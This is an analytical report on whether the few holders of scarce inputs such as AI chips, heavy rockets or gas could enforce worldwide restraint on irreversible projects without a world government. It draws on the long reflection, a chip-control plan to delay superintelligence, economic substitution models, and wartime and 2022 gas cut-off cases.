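# Chokepoint resources as a basis for restraint without world government

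## The proposal and the argument behind it

Chokepoint control might stop everyone in the world from doing something dangerous or irreversible without first setting up a world government. The few parties that control a resource essential to such a project, such as advanced computer chips or heavy rockets, withhold it or supply it only to those who accept rules and inspections. Governments already do roughly this with highly enriched uranium and plutonium to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It is much less clear whether this could work for other projects, and for how long.

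Part of the interest in holding everyone back at once comes from a proposal in moral philosophy, the long reflection.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is worth doing. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill imagined a world in which the risk of extinction has fallen to practically zero and people know far more than they do now. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, while doing more or less nothing about moving to the stars.

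Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places the idea in a sequence, which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity first brings existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanently ruined prospects) down to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. Nobody has settled how long the reflection should take. The forum encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* collects suggestions that range from "centuries (or more)" to a million years.

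The case for waiting starts from the risk of moral error. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reprints MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who worked at ethics all his life and still thought slavery justified. People today probably hold some views that are about as bad without knowing which, so it would be rash to spread those views across the galaxy. The delay also looks short compared with the future it protects. Earth should stay habitable for up to about a billion years, and stars will burn for far longer. Ten thousand years is 0.001 per cent of a billion, and a million years is 0.1 per cent.

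MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one candidate for an intermediate state from which society could steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It still lists keeping options open and a very low level of catastrophic risk among the things such a state needs.

Launching self-copying probes is the clearest example of an act to avoid. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes small, very fast spacecraft that would build settlements on arrival and then build more spacecraft. One burst of launches might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. Whoever wrote the probes' instructions could fix the values of those settlements for billions of years.

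Claiming the resources of the solar system is a nearer possibility. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that dominated the solar system would therefore dominate economically too. It is uncertain whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output could use that lead to claim 90 per cent of the solar system. If it could, waiting would leave everyone else worse off.

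*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restraint for a nearer danger and a shorter time than MacAskill does. Its draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, potentially for decades. MacAskill's restraint could last millennia, and his reflecting civilisation would already have vast intelligence.

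### Why restraint is fragile

Restraint here means not pursuing an irreversible or dangerous project despite being able to. It is hard to maintain when a single defector can undo it. For example, one country could send probes to the stars even if every other country refrained.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how a single rogue settlement could then harm everybody else. It could join a race for territory that burns up resources for the sake of speed, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might even be able to trigger a collapse of the vacuum that destroys all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, though nobody knows whether physics allows this. Nobody could punish such acts in time, because news of them might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. With enough settlements, even a tiny chance of disaster at each one makes a disaster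 somewhere nearly certain.

Something similar happens on Earth with far fewer parties. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 parties can launch probes and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given century. The chance that all of them hold off for one century is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. For ten centuries it is about two in a billion. Real parties are not independent, and the odds are better if they share good reasons for holding off, but those reasons would have to be very strong to make lasting restraint likely.

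For AI, they might be fairly strong. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In Carlsmith's counterexample, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country alone rushes, 60 per cent if the rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

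If a country's rival is rushing, rushing too looks sensible, because it lowers extinction risk and puts that country in charge if things go well. If the rival is holding off, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the country could easily decide that no gain is worth that. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are then both stable, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

Carlsmith also sees where the hopeful version fails. A government that does not believe in the danger will rush regardless of what the others do, and it will not want an agreement either. A cautious developer can slow down on its own, but only while its lead lasts.

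Restraint looks harder to achieve in space than in AI. The fear that makes Carlsmith's two countries hold back is mostly missing, because a country that claims asteroids and sunlight has no particular reason to expect that doing so will destroy it. 80,000 Hours doubts that simple delay would work, because a growing private industry wants to launch and governments worry about what their adversaries will do in orbit.

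### The usual answer

The usual answer is to put a single authority in charge. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the general form of this arrangement a singleton. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world government is one example, a sufficiently powerful AI would be another, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces might also qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, so a singleton meant to govern the settlement of space should be in place before the first such colony is.

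Several writers on space come close to this answer. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that expansion into space brings unacceptable risks, including interplanetary war and totalitarian rule. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that better institutions could reduce those risks, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually including federal government on a planetary and interplanetary scale. *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defence* calls "global governance without government" vague and unworkable for defending Earth against asteroids. The nightwatchman proposal would put a superintelligent guard on every departing probe, with enough power to overrule the colony it travels with. Its authors say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guard would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

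Using any of these to protect a long reflection is somewhat circular, because setting up a world government or an unremovable guard is itself a large decision that may be impossible to reverse. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever. Another version of the encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* records this circularity as a general criticism of the idea, since getting existential risk close to zero would almost certainly take irreversible choices about space and global governance, which the reflection was supposed to make. Carlsmith doubts that a body with a global monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer.

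So there is a reason to want a weaker tool. It would have to stop the irreversible act without deciding who rules, and ideally it would expire on its own.

### The alternative

A chokepoint is an input that an activity needs, that has no ready substitute, and whose supply a few parties control. Those parties are the holders, and the parties that need the input but don't control its supply are the outsiders. Under the proposal, the holders enforce restraint on the outsiders by deciding who gets the input and on what terms. Nobody has to police every laboratory and launch site, because a project without the input never gets far enough to need policing.

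The invented numbers above show the attraction of a chokepoint. If only three parties can launch, and each still has a 1 per cent chance of defecting per century, the probability that all three hold off is 97 per cent for one century and 74 per cent for ten. Both are far higher than two in a billion. Over 10,000 years, though, the probability falls to about 5 per cent, so even a chokepoint that never weakened could not sustain the longer versions of the long reflection by itself.

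The closest thing to a worked example concerns AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose own announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. The group considers this feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in places under their strong influence. The two governments then delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other countries join later in exchange for a share of the benefits, but the plan does not strictly need them, since they cannot do much with AI without the chips.

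In this report's terms, the United States and China are the holders and nearly everyone else is an outsider. Critics called the arrangement a "global panopticon", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that charge.

### Five premises

The general argument needs five things to be true.

1. Every route to the forbidden act needs the input.
2. A few parties control the supply of the input.
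3. Those parties can refuse it, or attach conditions to it, at a cost they will bear.
4. They notice evasion, and they agree among themselves.
5. Outsiders cannot replace the input before the restraint has served its purpose.

The holders can keep everyone else from the act for as long as necessary if and only if all five conditions are met.

Premise 1 is stricter than it looks, because one overlooked route would make it false. For example, controlling heavy rockets is an obvious way to keep people from settling space, but it would fail if a small rocket could launch the small probes that 80,000 Hours describes. Premise 2 depends largely on the number of suppliers, which is low for advanced chips.

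Premise 3 is about money and politics. Suppose the United States led the world in AI and wanted to keep the resulting technology at home. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world observes that American firms would compete fiercely to sell it abroad, and the government would have to block sales that make the country richer. It could, but many Americans would have reason to object.

Premise 4 covers the holders as well as the outsiders. Denying an input to others does not restrain its owners, so the holders must also agree not to carry out the forbidden project themselves, and they must catch cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent for a secret programme. The group calculates that such a programme would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

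Premise 5 compares how long the restraint has to last with the replacement time, which is how long an outsider needs to make the input itself, find a substitute or learn to do without. The replacement time for advanced chips is currently long. Forethought notes that no single country could make them alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. Holders might lengthen the replacement time further. One commenter on the Plan A announcement argued that a freeze on AI should also shrink chip-making capacity and ban research into more efficient chips, so that anyone who quit the deal would need as long as possible to resume.

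Still, the people who have thought hardest about a chip agreement do not expect it to last. Astral Codex Ten predicts a decade or two, because treaties collapse, hidden programmes make progress, and better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware that a dangerous AI needs. That may be enough for a project that needs 10 or 20 years of safety research, but it is far short of the centuries Ord has in mind, unless someone uses that time to build a more durable arrangement.

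The most serious threat to premise 5 is cheap automated industry. With AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can), an outsider could design and run factories without the scarce experts whose knowledge protects today's holders. If those factories could also build more factories, the outsider might build its own chip plants or rocket factories long before the restraint had served its purpose.

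Before that point, a chokepoint might also restrain whoever is ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it, and suggests that other countries might maintain a balance of power by threatening to withhold essential components for chip-making. That threat would not work against a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain.

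Very little has been written on this argument as a whole. Plan A comes closest, but it covers only one input and one project. The rest of the evidence comes from separate literatures on nuclear safeguards, trade in minerals, export controls on chips, the economics of power and launch, and the engineering of self-replicating machines, and most of that work was written to answer other questions. Even the work that sounds most relevant often addresses a related but different problem. For instance, Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* examines whether one actor could physically stop others from leaving Earth by filling orbit with debris. It finds that setting off a chain of satellite collisions would probably not block departure, though it might raise costs and close some routes for a while. This is a separate question from whether the same actor could get further by refusing to sell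 rockets.

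## What makes a scarce input a chokepoint

Many inputs are scarce, but most give their suppliers little power over what other people build. A chokepoint input has to meet seven criteria: necessity, low substitutability, concentrated supply, excludability, detectability, quantifiability and a long replacement time.

Four of the seven criteria come from work on AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments might regulate AI through compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. The other three criteria concern how well an outsider can manage without the input. Their closest precedent is *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020), which tries to identify the goods a government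 should treat as strategic.

Ding and Dafoe judge how strategic an asset is by multiplying three factors: its importance (economic or military usefulness), its externality (costs or benefits that individual firms and military branches ignore), and how far that externality favours one nation over its rivals. A zero on any factor makes the product zero. Infantry platoons need M240 machine guns, for example, but Ding and Dafoe don't count them as strategic because most countries can easily build or buy them. The criteria for a chokepoint combine in the same way, so an input that meets six of them but has a ready substitute is useless as a chokepoint.

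Ding and Dafoe's "dependency-strategic" goods are nearly chokepoints because they are essential, have few substitutes, and come from a market that someone could plausibly cut off. But Ding and Dafoe write for the importing country, which wants to know what it might lose, so they say less about whether a supplier could tell who has the good and how much they have. Their third factor, advantage over a rival, also matters less here, since holders can enforce restraint without gaining such an advantage.

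### Control of the supply

Supply is concentrated if a few parties acting together could withhold nearly all of it. Platinum meets this test, since Russia and South Africa have produced about 90 per cent of it since 1990. Most machine tools did not meet it in 1986, when the United States designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe point out that many countries made the standard models, and that the limits restricted the growth of new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain. However, Japan dominated American imports of some specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics. Whether supply counts as concentrated therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the input, because an industry with dozens of suppliers may still depend on one machine that hardly anyone makes.

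An input is excludable if whoever has it can stop others from using it. AI chips are excludable because their owner can unplug them or refuse to rent them out, and two users cannot run different computations on the same capacity at the same time. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, which was not excludable because anyone who has a published method can use it and pass it on.

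An input is detectable if an outsider cannot gather or use enough of it for the forbidden project without the holders noticing. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a cluster needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. They concede that someone could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

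A trained AI model is much harder to detect than the chips needed to train it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The files for the top openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Quantifiability means that the holders can measure how much of the input someone has and compare it with what the project needs. Chips are easy to measure, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Talent fails this test because citation counts and similar measures vary by field and favour older researchers. Comparing the amount with what the project needs is harder, even for chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less compute than a regulatory threshold can sometimes match the leading models if its users spend more compute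 when running it, such as by generating many answers and choosing among them. An exact count of chips is therefore a less reliable guide to what their owner can do.

Sastry and colleagues score compute "high" on all four properties. Data, algorithms, talent and trained models each score "low" on at least one. The scores are their own judgements, and they compare compute only with other inputs and outputs of AI training. They also don't show how much an outsider loses when the supply stops.

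### Necessity and substitution

An input is necessary for a project if the project yields nothing without it. The same input can be necessary for one project but not another. The most capable general AI models need large amounts of compute, but some specialised systems do impressive things with far less, so a limit on large clusters could miss a dangerous specialised system.

Substitutability is a matter of degree: how much does the project lose when it has less of the input? Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

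$$Y = \left[aR^{\rho} + (1-a)X^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $R$ is the scarce input and $X$ is everything else. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily $X$ can replace $R$. If both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1, and $a$ is $R$'s share of total costs.

Suppose $a$ is 0.01, so the scarce input accounts for 1 per cent of costs, and holders cut its supply by 90 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1, and output becomes

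$$Y = \left[0.01 \times 0.1^{-1} + 0.99\right]^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.09} \approx 0.92$$

The loss is about 8 per cent. The same calculation for other elasticities and other cuts gives very different losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost after a 20% cut | After a 90% cut | After a total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 83% | 100% |
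| 0.05 | 2.7% | 87% | 100% |

The input costs the same in every row, so its importance can't be judged from its low cost. The table also shows that an input can be necessary without having low substitutability. At an elasticity of 0.5, an outsider produces nothing without the input, but still produces 92 per cent of normal output with a tenth of the normal supply. Such an input is a poor chokepoint unless the holders can cut off almost all of the supply.

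The size of the supply cut matters about as much as the elasticity of substitution. Even at an elasticity of 0.05, which allows almost no substitution, losing a fifth of the supply reduces output by less than 3 per cent, so a restriction that still lets through 80 per cent of the normal flow achieves little.

The function is only a rough guide. Real elasticities probably fall as a cut deepens, because people give up the easiest uses first. A project to build one dangerous thing also doesn't have "output" in the way an economy does, so an 8 per cent loss might mean finishing a few months late or failing altogether.

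### Olson's objection

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) that no single good is indispensable. His main case was Britain, which got through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine despite depending heavily on trade.

A column on the economics website VoxEU gives evidence from the Second World War. Before the war, Britain relied on foreign sources for nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war. Calories per person nevertheless stayed roughly constant, and after a dip at the end of 1939, food stocks never fell below their pre-war level. Britain grew more food and gave up luxuries. For Olson, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", and a rich country can give up many uses before it reaches the essential ones.

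Allied analysts thought German arms production could not do without ball bearings, in effect assuming an elasticity of substitution of zero. About half of Germany's ball bearing capacity was in a few factories around Schweinfurt. American bombers largely destroyed those factories between August and October 1943, taking heavy losses, but this had almost no effect on German war production. The Germans switched to plain bearings in the many machines that didn't need ball bearings, kept the remaining ball bearings for uses that did, and rebuilt capacity in scattered locations.

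Olson thought cut-offs fail mainly when the target is rich and enough of the good still gets through for essential uses. Germany in 1944 did not meet either condition for long. It lost access to Romania's oilfields in August, and repeated bombing of its synthetic-oil plants pushed fuel supply permanently below consumption. The plan for the Ardennes offensive that December relied on capturing Allied fuel.

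Olson's argument applies less strongly to chokepoints, because he was writing about attempts to weaken a whole economy, while the holders of a chokepoint want to stop a single project, which has fewer ways to adapt. And if everyone else adapts easily, denial does them less harm, which makes it easier for the holders to keep denying the input.

But a government that badly wants the project can give it priority for whatever supply remains. Suppose the project normally uses a tenth of the country's supply. A 90 per cent cut then leaves exactly enough for it, and everyone else goes without. To stop the project, denial has to reduce the total supply below what the project alone needs, which takes a much deeper cut than hurting the economy does. This is why the AI Futures Project worries about the last 1.5 per cent of chips.

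### The German gas cut-off

Germany's experience in 2022 was close to an experiment on Olson's argument. Germany had been buying about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of its primary energy. In March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Moll, Schularick and other economists forecast that a complete stop to imports from Russia would cost Germany 1 to 3 per cent of output in the first year. Studies funded by unions and business associations predicted 6 to 12 per cent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

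Russia then cut the gas off itself, partly in June and completely by the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in the three previous years. The lost Russian gas amounted to 41 per cent of earlier consumption. Germany increased its imports from other countries by the equivalent of 33 per cent of earlier consumption and used 20 per cent less gas. It also put an extra 10 per cent into storage.

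The economy grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries cut production by up to 20 per cent, but the collapse did not spread down the supply chain, as many people had feared it would, partly because manufacturers imported gas-intensive products instead of making them.

The predictions of 6 to 12 per cent look clearly wrong, even though Moll and Schularick were assessing their own forecast and growth figures can't show what would have happened if Russian gas had kept flowing. Industry's gas use fell by 26 per cent. If gas had been impossible to substitute, industrial production should have fallen by about as much, but it barely changed.

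The forecast was too optimistic in one area. Power stations were expected to burn 45 per cent less gas but burned only 2 per cent less, because French nuclear plants were producing too little and a drought had reduced hydropower. The output figures also understate the harm to German workers, whose real wages had their largest fall since at least 1950.

Policy also helped. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), the government paid households and firms support based on their past gas use, so everyone still had a reason to save gas. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) stresses that such forecasts assume intact price signals and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy.

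Moll and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the damage without knowing the elasticity. The loss, as a share of national spending, is roughly

$$\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s\right) \times \left|\Delta \log m\right|$$

where $s$ is the share of spending that goes on the input, $\Delta s$ is how much that share rises, and $m$ is the quantity imported. If imports fall by 30 per cent and the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the loss is about 1 per cent. The share did roughly quadruple in Germany. If an input were truly irreplaceable, spending on it would rise far more than that.

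I would not read too much into Germany as evidence against chokepoints, though,

 because Russia was never the only seller. Other exporters filled most of the gap, so the case mainly shows what happens when supply is not concentrated. The part that did test substitution was the 20 per cent fall in consumption, and the table above gives a loss of only 2.7 per cent for a cut of that size even at an elasticity of 0.05. At the same elasticity a 90 per cent cut would cost 87 per cent. Germany never came near a cut that deep.

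The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war with Iran was a larger shock. Although a strait is a route rather than an input, blocking it has much the same effect as withholding what passes through it. New Energy World reports that world oil supply fell by more than 10 per cent in March. The International Monetary Fund still expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, against 3.5 per cent in 2025. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) describes resilient rich economies and vulnerable poor ones, which fits Olson's view that wealth makes substitution easier. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) explains that strong investment in AI offset part of the shock, which makes the episode a messy test.

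The Strait of Hormuz is a tighter chokepoint for liquefied natural gas than for oil. Sassi (2026), in *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz*, reports that oil flows through the strait fell by 77 per cent between late 2025 and mid-2026, while flows of liquefied natural gas fell by 92 per cent. Some of the oil could leave by pipeline instead, but gas from Qatar's main export plant has no other route.

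### Why substitution gets easier with time

In the first week of a cut-off, an outsider can change little except how it runs the machines it already has. Within a year it can modify those machines and find new suppliers, and within ten it can design different machines. New options can't increase the loss, since the outsider can ignore them. The elasticity of substitution therefore tends to rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of German glassmakers, who couldn't switch their furnaces from gas to fuel oil overnight but did switch them later.

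An outsider moves up the rows of the table as time passes. If its elasticity rose from 0.1 to 0.5 over some years, the loss from the same 90 per cent cut would shrink from 83 to 8 per cent, even with the embargo still in place.

Elasticity also tends to be higher for an economy than for any one factory. Even if no factory can use less gas per unit of output, the factories that need the most gas can shrink while others grow. This may explain why industry leaders, who knew that many of their own processes could not run without gas, were so pessimistic in 2022. A forbidden project is more like one of those factories than the whole economy, so engineers' estimates are more relevant to it, at least in the short run.

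### Replacement time and stockpiles

The replacement time depends on the outsider's quickest way of managing without the holders. During part of that time it can live off its stockpile, so

$$\text{period of real denial} = \text{replacement time} - \text{time that stockpiles last}$$

If the result is zero or less, the outsider replaces the input before it runs out, and the denial never stops anything.

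Ding and Dafoe describe the case of Avtex, an American company that announced in November 1988 that it was closing. Avtex was the only producer of rayon fibres that American missile and rocket manufacturers needed. The manufacturers could have certified other sources or adapted other fibres, but the remaining rayon would have run out first. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

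Nitrates were only a temporary chokepoint in the First World War. Germany needed them for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. The British navy blocked the shipments, which severely hampered German explosives production, but German industry learned to make nitrogen compounds synthetically, and the war went on for years.

Scarce inputs tend to be slowest to replace when making them requires know-how that builds up through practice. Chinese firms still lag behind the leading makers of aircraft engines despite government support. Stealth fighters depend on knowledge spread across whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. EUV lithography, which prints the patterns on the most advanced chips, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

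Learning to do without a scarce input can be much faster. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An outsider with a hundredth of the compute it needs would close that gap in about four years at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest, without acquiring more chips, provided it could develop or copy the new algorithms.

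How long a stockpile lasts depends on who gets to use it. Suppose an outsider needs eight years to replace an input and has two years' supply at its normal rate of use. If everyone keeps drawing on the stock at that rate, it runs out six years before the replacement is ready. If the forbidden project accounts for a quarter of normal use and the government reserves the whole stock for it, the stock lasts all eight years and the project never has to stop.

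During the Hormuz crisis, members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed in March 2026 to release 400 million barrels of oil from their stocks, which the IEA describes as its largest release ever. At that month's rate of loss, the release would have filled the gap for about five weeks. Bypass pipelines take years, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Making the Strait of Hormuz less relevant would cost $40 billion*, reports the IEA's warning that doing without the strait will be neither easy nor quick. In *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), the IEA also credits other routes, other suppliers and flexible refiners with helping to make up the loss.

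A country can burn oil only once, but it can use durable inputs such as chips and machine tools for years, so the equipment it has already installed acts as a stockpile. Cutting off new supplies limits growth but doesn't reduce existing capacity until that equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. To stop a project that existing equipment could complete, the chokepoint's holders would also have to find and control that equipment.

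Outsiders who see a cut-off coming can also buy extra supplies of the input while it is still for sale and start on a replacement early, so the period of denial starts later and ends sooner. Barnett expects some states to stockpile compute if they anticipate a global ban on advanced AI. Holders therefore have some reason to give little warning, which is hard to do while negotiating rules in the open.

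The table below restates the criteria as tests for the inputs in later sections.

| Criterion | Test | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The project yields nothing without the input | Compute for the most capable general AI models | Large amounts of compute for some specialised AI systems |
| Low substitutability | A deep cut in the input costs the project nearly as much of its output | Fuel for German forces in late 1944 | Ball bearings in Germany in 1943 |
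| Concentrated supply | A few parties acting together could withhold nearly all of it | Platinum | Standard machine tools in 1986 |
| Excludability | Whoever has the input can stop others from using it | AI chips | The RSA algorithm |
| Detectability | An outsider cannot gather or use enough for the project unnoticed | A large AI data centre | A copy of a trained AI model |
| Quantifiability | Holders can measure how much an outsider has and compare it with what the project needs | AI chips, as long as the amount the project needs stays known | Research talent |
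| Long replacement time | Replacement takes longer than stockpiles last, by at least as long as the restraint is meant to hold | Rayon fibres for American rockets in 1988, for a short restraint | Nitrates for Germany in the First World War |

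## From holding an input to changing what others do

A country can hold a chokepoint without having leverage, and even leverage may not be enough to enforce restraint. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, but this gave the Dutch government little leverage when the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. China had much more leverage with its rare-earth metals in 2025 and used them to win tariff cuts from the United States, but this did not lead anyone to give up a dangerous project.

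Leverage here means the ability to get others to do what they would rather not do, which is how the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger define power. Whether a holder needs leverage depends on how it uses the input.

### Denial, monitoring and conditional supply

Denial, or refusing to supply the input, works whether or not the outsider changes its mind, so it does not require leverage. But the holder loses a customer, and the outsider gets an immediate reason to start developing a replacement.

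Monitoring means tracking who buys the input, how much they buy and what they use it for. It stops nothing by itself, but holders can use it to decide whom to refuse. It works only while outsiders keep buying from the holders. Frequent refusals make monitoring less effective, because customers who turn to smugglers or domestic suppliers drop out of the holders' records.

Under conditional supply, the holder sells only to those who accept rules or inspection. This needs leverage, since an outsider can reject the terms. Its advantage over denial is that ordinary uses can continue. For example, a country could buy chips for its hospitals while inspectors check that nobody is using them to train a forbidden model.

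Once durable goods are delivered, the holder loses much of its influence unless the buyer still needs parts, software or repairs. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, sees this kind of leverage in the servicing that American and allied firms still provide to China's chip industry. The holder's conditions may also have nothing to do with restraint. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how great powers could attach conditions to AI exports to win allies and shut a rival out of markets.

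### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call it "weaponized interdependence" when a state uses the world's economic networks against others. Such networks tend to develop hubs. Banks, for instance, join the messaging system that most other banks already use, and each new member makes it more attractive to the next. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can exploit them.

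A state with authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers can see everyone. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The two effects are close to monitoring and denial, although Farrell and Newman are writing about networks and set aside ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

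To influence other countries through a hub it owns, a state also needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give its operators orders. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies can monitor these messages and exclude countries from the system, as long as they agree. The United States can monitor a great deal of internet traffic without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

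Institutions can change quickly after a shock. In Krugman's interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell recounted how SWIFT, with help from friends in the US Treasury, fended off the FBI's requests for data before September 2001. After the attacks, the Treasury changed sides. A government that wanted to ration heavy rockets for the sake of a long reflection would probably need a similar change, because export-control laws exist to protect national security, not to give humanity time to think.

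In the same interview, Farrell said that weaponized interdependence was never an equilibrium, because the more a state uses its chokepoints, the more other states defend themselves or retaliate. In 2025, *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, warned that the United States had to defend its interests against rivals with their own chokepoints. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell 2026) summarises a newer article by Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan that calls the result a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to make itself safer threatens the others, who respond in kind.

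Farrell also says that the Biden administration often tried to use chokepoints for good and sometimes had trouble seeing that others doubted its right to do so. Holders who claimed to be protecting humanity's future would face the same doubt. An outsider that doubts their motives will look for another supplier even if it has no interest in the forbidden project.

### How much control is enough

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a powerful country that threatens to withdraw its inputs unless foreign firms and governments do as it asks. Each target can comply and keep the supply, or refuse and manage without it. The most the country can demand depends on how much worse off the target would be without the supply.

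Suppose an outsider gets 10 units of benefit a year with the holder's input and 4 without it. It will accept conditions that reduce its benefit by up to 6 units. If a rival supplier raises the outsider's benefit without the holder's input from 4 to 8, the outsider will accept a reduction of at most 2. If the outsider values the forbidden project at 7, it will reject a ban even before the rival appears, and the holder can then only withhold the input.

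How bad the fallback is depends heavily on the holder's market share. If the holder controls a share $\omega$ of the outsider's foreign supply and withdraws it, the effective price of that supply is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can switch between different countries' versions of the same input. (The earlier elasticity was about replacing the input with something else.) Clayton and colleagues use a value of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services, which gives these multiples:

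| Share the holder controls | Price multiple, finance | Price multiple, other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 2.5 |

The last few percentage points matter most, especially when switching is hard. If the outsider can make some of the input at home, the damage is smaller than these multiples suggest.

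Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that an alternative supplier with 10 per cent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and connected it to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The alternative supplier gains less power than the holder loses, so buyers can diversify without coming under the new supplier's control.

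The chokepoints that governments use most are close to monopolies. Fishman notes in *Foreign Affairs* that the dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions and that Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips.

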